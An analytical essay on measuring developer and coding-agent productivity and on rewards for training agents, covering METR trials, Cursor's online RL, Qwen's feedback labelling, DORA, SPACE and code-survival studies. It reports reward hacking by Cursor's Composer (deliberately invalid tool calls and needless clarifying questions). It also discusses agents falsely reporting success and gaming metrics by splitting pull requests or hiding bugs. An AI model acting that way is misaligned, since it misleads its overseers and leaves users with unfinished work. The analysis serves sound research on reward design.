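Programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's outputs, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues also found that AI slowed the programmers down more on tasks they knew well, but caution that it could still save a lot of time on small or unfamiliar projects.

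Self-reports can also understate gains. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which programmers wrote a small web server 56 per cent faster with Copilot but estimated the gain at about 35 per cent. A company therefore can't correct its survey results by subtracting a fixed amount for optimism.

### What changed by 2026

The tools in that trial are long out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

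Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than estimated. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

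An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to account for the missing tasks and people. It estimated a 20 per cent speedup, compared with 6 per cent for the data as collected, but its assumptions were chosen to favour large gains.

The follow-up is therefore good reason to stop quoting the 19 per cent slowdown as a fact about current tools. Epoch AI found further evidence, which it calls suggestive of a speedup but not proof of one, in OpenAI's Codex repository. It estimated the effort represented by each contributor's daily work, and the share of working days that reached at least 12 hours of effort rose from 7 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 25 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

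None of this shows that people have become better at estimating their gains. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI speeds up some low-value work. For example, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week, but they would never have spent a week on it.

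METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The problem extends beyond METR's respondents. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of studies of AI coding assistants, found the most consistently positive results in studies that asked people about their productivity. Objective measurements gave substantially more neutral and negative results.

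### Rewarding a completion model for acceptances

Cursor trains its completion model, Tab, directly on what users accept. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how Cursor turned this traffic into a reward.

They wanted to raise the acceptance rate, because unwanted suggestions distract people. But a model that maximised the rate alone would suggest almost nothing except closing brackets. They therefore chose a threshold. Suppose a suggestion is worth showing if the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. The model then gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

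0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.15 when p, the probability that the user accepts it, is 40 per cent and −0.15 when p is 10 per cent, so the model does best by showing the first suggestion and withholding the second. The same method works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one.

On its own, this reward would still encourage the model to split suggestions. A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average. If the model splits it in two and users who accept the first half always accept the second, the average rises to 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's size, which could remove most of this incentive.

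The new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but rejected fewer. For example, if they had accepted 30 of the old model's 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 38 per cent of 79, which is again about 30, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Fewer unwanted suggestions would make it easier to concentrate, but these figures don't show that the accepted code was any better.

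Collecting this feedback also requires a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, in which the software records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The time limit means that a suggestion is recorded as rejected even if the user is still checking it carefully.

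### Training an agent on live use

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes a similar method for Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then runs its usual evaluations and releases the new version if nothing has become much worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

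Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved version, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small, but they come from real projects. Real use also avoids a problem with simulated tasks that Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, reports in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*: the model sometimes recognises a simulated environment and tries tricks to get a better reward.

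Composer also found ways to exploit its reward in live training. The model has to write a tool call in a set format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so a failed task that contained one received no penalty. The model learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by counting invalid calls as failures.

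The other trick, asking unnecessary clarifying questions, was harder to spot because it looked polite. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so a model that asked a question instead of editing avoided the risk of a lower score. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. If an edit has a 30 per cent chance of being good, its expected reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so asking a question scores better even when the request is clear. The share of responses with edits began to fall, and Cursor changed the reward after noticing the trend. Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but that is harmless because a user who sees no suggestion keeps typing, whereas an agent that does nothing leaves the user with the bug they asked it to fix.

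Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will complain. They add that a reward that captures what users want must lead to a better model, but this is true by definition and doesn't help anyone tell whether a particular reward does so. Both tricks they describe left users with visibly unfinished work, and a trick that left users happy with bad code would be much harder to notice.

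Cursor still uses tests alongside user feedback. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, the agent has to rebuild a feature deleted from a working project, and tests provide the reward.

### Feedback in Qwen's conversations

Whether users accept and keep an edit reveals little about what went wrong, but they often explain the problem in their next message. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team used such messages from senior software engineers at its company who used a coding assistant in their daily work.

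A language model labelled 535,737 rounds from 125,528 conversations, each round consisting of a user's message and the assistant's full response. It had to quote the words that justified each label and choose "neutral" when in doubt. It recorded separately whether the user was being fair. Leaving out the opening requests, 76.6 per cent of messages were neutral, 20.0 per cent negative and 3.5 per cent positive, since people mostly respond to good work by asking for the next thing.

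The complaints are more informative than the praise. Of the negative messages, 56.6 per cent concerned mistakes in carrying out the work, such as a height limit that one user said still had no effect, and 21.1 per cent concerned misunderstandings. The positive messages often give the assistant permission to continue. Half of the eight examples the Qwen Team prints, including "do it", approve a plan that the assistant had not yet carried out.

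The team compared three ways of training on these conversations, including ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate every response equally. Another method also trains on every response, but gives those that users liked a weight of 1.2 and those they criticised 0.8. Across three versions of SWE-bench, ordinary fine-tuning scored 41.8 per cent on average, and a weight of 0.8 for criticised responses raised this to 44.4 per cent. A weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1 per cent, and ignoring criticised responses gave 37.2 per cent. Presumably much of the work in a criticised response is sound, and the model learns less from that work when the response is given too little weight or left out.

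The third method, Span-KTO, pushes the model away from criticised responses instead of just imitating them less. For each response it calculates

r = log(probability under the current model) − log(probability under a frozen earlier copy)

An r above zero means that training has made the response more likely. The method then compares r with z, a running average of r over other responses, and minimises

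- −σ(β(r − z)) if the user approved
- −σ(−β(r − z)) if the user criticised

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to r. Minimising the loss raises r for approved responses and lowers it for criticised ones. The model still imitates the neutral ones.

Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks the team tried. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 59.8 per cent, compared with 54.2 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. The largest gain was on Aone-bench, a private benchmark of the company's own software tasks, where the score rose from 14.8 to 28.1 per cent.

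The 13.3-point gain is over a model trained to imitate all the work, including what users had rejected, so it measures the value of the labels rather than of the whole training run. The team also chose β by comparing SWE-bench scores, which may slightly inflate the results on that benchmark. But changing β moved the Verified score by at most about 3.5 points, less than the 5.6-point gain.

### How robust users are as graders

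The Qwen Team considers users the most faithful graders of an agent, and relatively robust ones, because they judge it by whether its work is useful. The programmers in METR's study also had good reason to care whether AI was useful, but on average they were wrong about whether it saved them time.

Specific complaints are much better evidence than general satisfaction. A user who writes that a height limit still has no effect is describing what is on the screen, while one who says that AI saved an hour has to guess how long the work would have taken without it. A company that trains on user feedback should probably rely most on specific complaints.

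Labelling can't do much to identify undeserved approval. The model labelled 98.9 per cent of users' evaluations as reasonable, but the team had already removed most command output from the conversations. Without that output, the model usually couldn't have detected that a user was satisfied with broken code, although it could detect when a user blamed the assistant for following instructions.

Labelling a response by the user's next message gives a model a reason to hide its failures. Suppose an agent working on the online shop can't get refunds to work. If it admits this, the user will probably complain, which counts against the response. If it reports success and the user doesn't try a refund, the next message is likely to be about something else. The label is then neutral, and Span-KTO trains the model to imitate the false report. Users have little time to discover the failure, since half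 of the conversations ended within three rounds and 90 per cent within eight. Agents already misreport success in real sessions, and research that Smyth and colleagues cite found that human feedback can make models more convincing without making them more accurate.

Qwen's results are some evidence against this worry, since a model can't raise its SWE-bench score just by pleasing people. But the team trained on old conversations, in which users were reacting to an assistant that had not yet learned from their reactions. The experiment doesn't test whether users' feedback stays reliable as a model gets better at pleasing them. Cursor's repeated training comes closer to testing this, and its model learned at least two ways to game the reward.

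Waiting longer before giving the reward would catch more hidden failures, but it conflicts with how Cursor trains Composer. The method needs feedback on the current version of the model, and that feedback usually arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. If a customer discovers the broken refunds after 30 days, a company that releases a new version every five hours will have released 144 more by then.

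## Delivery speed, defects and frameworks of several measures

Companies have long judged teams of programmers partly by failures that customers discover weeks after a release. They also measure how fast changes reach customers, how many bugs people report and how often teams have to undo a change. Any of these measures can mislead on its own, so some researchers recommend tracking several at once, in the hope that gaming one measure will show up in another.

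### The DORA measures

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now part of Google Cloud, has surveyed people in software organisations since 2014. In *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey defines five measures related to deployment, the step in which a team puts new code into service.

| Measure | Meaning | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Time from saving a change in the repository to running it in service | Throughput |
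| Deployment frequency | How often the team deploys | Throughput |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a deployment that needs immediate repair | Throughput |
| Change fail rate | Share of deployments that need immediate repair | Instability |
| Deployment rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned and follow an incident | Instability |

DORA validated its measures mostly through surveys, checking whether the answers correlated with each other and whether they predicted how well the organisation did. Harvey (2026) reports in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that the change fail rate did not correlate significantly with the other measures in 2014, so that year's definition of performance excluded it. In 2023 DORA redefined recovery time to exclude outages not caused by a software change, such as a data centre failure.

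Survey answers may move together for reasons other than performance. For example, an optimistic respondent could overstate both the team's speed and the company's success. *A Survey of DevOps Concepts and Challenges* (2019) cites Forsgren and Kersten, who recommend using system records as well as surveys. *Auditable DevOps Automation via VSM and GQM* (2026) makes another criticism, that the measures show how a team is performing but not why. They also leave out everything before the code is written. *DORA Really Needs Some SPACE* quotes Nicole Forsgren, who helped start the research, as saying that DORA "only goes from commit to production".

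DORA's best-known finding is that speed and stability go together, since the top teams do well on all five measures. Because this finding compares different teams, it doesn't show that a team will make its own software more stable by deploying more often. Similarly, fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones, even though any typist who speeds up makes more.

Surveys on AI suggest that throughput can rise while stability falls. Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, reports that in DORA's 2024 survey, a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 per cent lower throughput and 7.2 per cent lower stability. In 2025, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still lower stability.

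A failure rate can also improve because its denominator grew. If the online shop deploys 20 times a month and three deployments fail, its change fail rate is 15 per cent. If it splits the same work into 40 deployments and three still fail, the rate falls to 7.5 per cent. DORA recommends small changes because they are easier to understand and undo, but the lower rate doesn't show that the shop has gained anything. Harvey warns against making the measures into goals or using them to compare very different applications.

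### How much one developer's cycle time varies

Cycle time is the time from opening a ticket to closing it. In *No Silver Bullets*, Flournoy, Lee and Wu (2025) analysed 55,619 observations of 11,398 people in 216 organisations during 2022. Each observation was one person's median cycle time for a month. They separated differences between people from changes in the same person over time.

People who handled a larger share of bug tickets over the year had longer cycle times than their colleagues, but the same person tended to have shorter cycle times in months when they handled more bug tickets. Most effects were small. One more day of coding a week was associated with a cycle time about 8 per cent shorter.

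The variation within one person was far larger. The published estimates imply that a typical developer's cycle time is about two weeks in a median month, but under three days in one month in ten and over 40 days in another one in ten. Suppose Ann's typical cycle time is half of Ben's. If their months are independent, the same estimates imply that a manager comparing them on a single month's figures would find Ann's cycle time longer in about 31 per cent of months.

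A year's figures would be more reliable, but not necessarily valid. If Ann gets all the obscure bugs because she is good at them, she may look slow all year. Flournoy and colleagues advise managers to look for explanations in how the organisation works before praising or blaming individuals.

Much of this problem disappears with agents. A company can give two agents the same hundred tickets and identical copies of the code, then repeat the comparison, which it can't do with Ann and Ben.

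### Bug reports that are not about bugs

A defect count depends on someone deciding what a defect is, even though it seems more objective than timing tickets. In 2013, Herzig and colleagues checked bug reports from five projects and found that 33.8 per cent were misclassified, according to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). This can happen without anyone cheating. A customer who wants the shop to accept two discount codes at once may well call the missing feature a bug.

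Such loose labels let people improve the count once it affects their pay. Suppose the shop has 60 open bug reports, 20 of which are really feature requests. A manager offers the programmers a bonus for getting the number down to 30. They can reach 40 honestly by correcting the labels, then 30 by relabelling ten real bugs as feature requests, all without fixing anything. A tester paid for each bug found has the opposite incentive and can file a separate report for every product with a wrongly rounded price.

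The staff who kept new bugs on Post-It notes went further and left them out of the system. An agent that sorts incoming reports could leave bugs out too if its reward depended on the number of open bugs, so a separate grader should control the labels.

### SPACE

One response to such problems is to measure several things that are hard to improve together by gaming. Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, in *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (2021), proposed five dimensions, whose initials give the framework its name:

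- satisfaction and well-being
- performance, meaning the results of the work, such as reliability or customers' use of a feature
- activity, such as the number of commits or reviews
- communication and collaboration
- efficiency and flow, meaning progress with few delays or interruptions

"The SPACE of Developer Productivity" recommends a handful of measures from at least three dimensions, including at least one based on what people report about their experience. A team that already counts commits gains little by also counting pull requests, since both measure activity. It would learn more from the time pull requests take to merge and a survey question about productivity. Some of the measures should be in tension, so that a team that rushes its reviews, for example, scores better on speed but worse on review quality.

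Tracking several measures can reveal problems that a single measure would miss. At Microsoft, pull requests per developer rose by more than 20 per cent during the first two months of compulsory remote work early in the pandemic, while 78 per cent of developers reported burnout.

The SPACE article supports its framework with arguments and examples like this one, not with a trial. Storey and two colleagues later found a little evidence that its five dimensions cover what people mean by productivity, since the answers in their Microsoft survey fell into the same five groups. But all three had also co-written the SPACE article, and fewer than a tenth of developers or managers mentioned satisfaction, which is one of the dimensions.

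The survey also found that over half of the respondents traded quality for productivity, for reasons they considered good. Using measures that are in tension shows that such a trade was made, but not whether it was worthwhile.

### EngThrive

Microsoft's own system is more specific about trade-offs. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that covers tens of thousands of the company's developers. It has three dimensions and a guardrail, which is a measure that must not get worse while the others improve.

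| Part | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Speed | Time from first planning a feature to putting it in customers' hands |
| Ease | Time left for creating new value after meetings, incidents and other overheads |
| Quality | Pull requests completed per incident; time taken to contain an incident |
| Thriving (guardrail) | Developers' satisfaction; number of "bad developer days" |

Under a rule called "Do No Harm", an improvement in speed, ease or quality counts only if the other two hold steady or improve. If all three improve but developers are less happy, Microsoft treats this as a sign that something is wrong with the change.

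A bad day is one with too much friction from a combination of causes, such as failed builds, incidents and constant switching between tasks. By this definition, 52 per cent of developers' days were bad. Developers with at least three bad days a week were three times as likely to quit and produced 20 per cent less code. These links make the measure more credible, though people about to leave may write less code for other reasons.

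Houck and colleagues tested the system through case studies. In one, an organisation with thousands of developers cut back on meetings. Within eight weeks, uninterrupted time rose by 2.1 hours per developer per week, twice the gain in a control group, and bad days fell by 25 per cent. Lack of uninterrupted time is one cause of a bad day, but the extra time explained only half of the fall. In another study, developers received two unplanned days off during the pandemic. They made up the lost pull requests within 14 days, and the relief from burnout lasted 14 weeks.

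An organisation of about 4,000 developers gamed its measure of time to first pull request by giving new recruits a trivial first task, which cut that time by 30 per cent. Over the next year, these recruits completed 23 per cent more pull requests than a control group. Houck and colleagues conclude that gaming a well-chosen measure is beneficial. Here, the task made recruits set up their computers and learn how the team worked. An agent would get no such benefit from a trivial task such as correcting a typo, so the same measure would reward it only for finding typos. The evidence of success is also a count of pull requests, which *EngThrive* elsewhere describes as activity and not an outcome.

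Pull requests per incident has the same weakness as the change fail rate, since a team could double its score by splitting every pull request in two. People find this tedious, but an agent can do it in seconds. Microsoft limits the temptation to inflate scores by giving managers no figures on individuals and never using the measures to rank individuals. A company that trained an agent on these measures would remove that protection.

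### McKinsey and its critics

In 2023 McKinsey published its method for measuring developers' productivity, and a public dispute followed over whether to measure individuals at all. Kent Beck, a programmer known for his work on testing, and Gergely Orosz, a former engineering manager, replied that McKinsey measured only activity. They divided software work into effort, output, outcome and impact. For the shop, the effort might be a day spent on the discount function, the output the merged fix, the outcome customers who no longer abandon their baskets, and the impact higher profits.

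The best argument for McKinsey's position is that executives have to divide a budget between engineering and everything else. Sales and recruitment departments can report results for each employee, so an engineering department that reports nothing is asking executives to trust it without similar evidence. Effort and output are imperfect measures, but they are available sooner than profit and are easier to attribute to individuals.

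Beck and Orosz accept that executives need to decide how much to spend. Their best argument is that rewarding individuals distorts even the sales and recruiting measures that executives envy. Beck knew a star salesperson who always met the quarterly target by saving deals that were ready to close and closing them only when they were needed. Orosz worked with a recruiter who got every candidate to sign. Orosz later learned that some engineers believed they had been promised bonuses ten times what they received. Measuring outcomes instead of output therefore doesn't end gaming. Beck adds that anyone who attaches incentives to a measure will never get accurate data from it again, which is close to Austin's view.

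The critics have the stronger case about measuring individuals, and the cycle-time data support them. They would instead hold teams accountable for delivering something customers value each week, and have executives rely on their own judgement. This may work well in a company, but a training algorithm needs a number for each attempt. It is easier to apply Beck's advice to coding agents: ask in advance how a clever, motivated person would exploit an incentive. Xiaomi did much the same when it ran a "hack agent" on its training tasks.

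### Reverts and survival of agents' code

Reverting a change means undoing it after it has been merged. Projects revert code for many reasons, but a revert is usually a bad sign, and researchers can find many reverts in public records. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and looked for reverts within 90 days of the merge.

| Author | Pull requests followed by a revert | Odds compared with people (95% interval) |
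|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 0.60 to 1.36 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 0.79 to 1.25 |
| People | 11.5% | – |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 0.93 to 1.31 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 1.11 to 1.54 |

Only Codex and Devin differed clearly from people. But Kraishan searched for commits with revert-like messages that touched the file each pull request had changed most. This method can count a revert of somebody else's change to the same file, and it misses bad code that someone rewrote without a revert-like message. The comparison with Codex is especially weak, because most of its pull requests came from outside the 810 projects that supplied the human pull requests. The agents are also more than a year old.

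Survival, the time until someone changes or deletes a line, gives a fuller record than reverts. The company GitClear reported that the share of code revised within two weeks rose as AI assistants spread. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 215 projects to test whether agents' code is similarly short-lived. It found that people modified agents' lines at 0.83 times the rate of human lines in the same project when each pull request had equal weight, but it found no significant difference when each line had equal weight.

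Their example shows how much the weighting can matter. One pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. The share of code that has changed is 91 per cent if every line counts equally, but 1 per cent if every pull request does.

Code that survives as long as other code may still need more repairs. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, compared agents' and people's code in 182 projects up to May 2026. The overall rate of modification was similar, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46 per cent higher for agents' code. Agents' code needed roughly 6 per cent more maintenance for every additional ten percentage points in the share of changes a project merged without review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were more likely to need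 a follow-up fix within 30 days, with odds 1.62 times those for human pull requests.

In a later study, Rahman and colleagues analysed the same code in 88 ways to test how far such results depend on method. Code from the agents that people supervise most closely, mainly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more analyses than chance would explain. Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when every line counted as independent evidence. But lines in one project tend to change together, and after allowing for this, only three comparisons showed Devin's code changing sooner, no more than random labels would produce.

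They also reran Xia and Miller's design on their own data. It again showed no overall difference, but the result for corrective changes depended on how a program identified them. Agents' code therefore doesn't seem to be disposable. It probably needs more bug fixes, since two studies that compared code within projects found this, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

### A thousand merges

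An agent can tailor its code to a test but not to an incident, because it doesn't know what customers will do. This makes incidents attractive as a training signal, but there are too few of them. Suppose the shop merges 1,000 pull requests from an agent, and 1 per cent, or ten, cause an incident within 90 days. In four of these incidents, two changes that were harmless on their own caused the fault together, for example because one rounded prices and the other assumed they were unrounded. Only six incidents can then be clearly traced to one attempt, and the other 990 merges all get the same reward, whether the code is excellent or barely works.

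This signal is also hard to use with GRPO, which compares several attempts at one task. The shop merges only one attempt per task, so the others never reach customers. Comparing merges from different tasks would partly reward the agent for being assigned easy tasks.

Incidents are more useful for comparing versions of an agent, but this also takes a lot of data. If one version causes incidents in 1 per cent of merges and another in 2 per cent, there is about a one in eight chance that the worse version will cause no more incidents than the better one over 500 merges each. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the shop would need about 2,300 merges from each version. Detecting an improvement from 1 to 0.9 per cent would take nearly 150,000 from each. In Alenezi's simulation of software teams, which made its own assumptions about how AI affects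 failures, detecting the effect on stability took about 50 teams.

Survival provides more data, since every line has a lifetime, but it would be a worse reward. Nobody edits a function that nothing uses, so an agent could earn a high score with dead code. Good code in a busy part of the shop may change every week as customers ask for more, which would lower its score.

*Who Finishes the Job?* found that, within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits before the merge had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later fix. A company could use the number of commits as an early sign of trouble when choosing which merges to inspect. But if it rewarded agents for making few commits, they could put all their work in one commit.

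### Adding scores or allowing a veto

A company that uses several signals has to decide how to combine them. If it adds them up, an agent can offset a loss on one signal by raising whichever other is easiest to raise. A veto prevents this. FrontierCode's blockers, for example, give no credit to work that fails an essential check. EngThrive's "Do No Harm" rule works in nearly the same way for a whole organisation.

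With vetoes, however, a check's mistakes do more harm. If five independent checks each reject 5 per cent of good patches, together they reject 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 per cent. In a sum, one wrong rejection would only lower the score. Vetoes can also leave a model with nothing to learn from when every attempt at a hard task fails some check, whereas a sum would still give the highest score to the attempt that came closest.

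Vetoes are therefore best reserved for reliable checks on things that no other quality can replace, such as charging the right price. Opinions about readability are noisier, and they do less damage as part of a sum than as a veto. Xiaomi's reward follows this pattern, with the tests as the veto.

Incidents are too rare for the shop to use them to veto single attempts in training, but it can use them to veto a release. It could give a new version of the agent a small share of the work and withdraw it if failures rose by more than chance would explain. If a new version has no real effect on two guardrail measures, and each is equally likely to rise or fall by chance, independently of the other, at least one will appear to worsen three-quarters of the time. A rule that allowed no decline would block all of those harmless releases. But allowing small declines can let quality fall gradually. If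 each release may be 1 per cent worse than the last, ten releases can lower quality by almost 10 per cent without a veto, unless the shop also compares each new version with a fixed older one.
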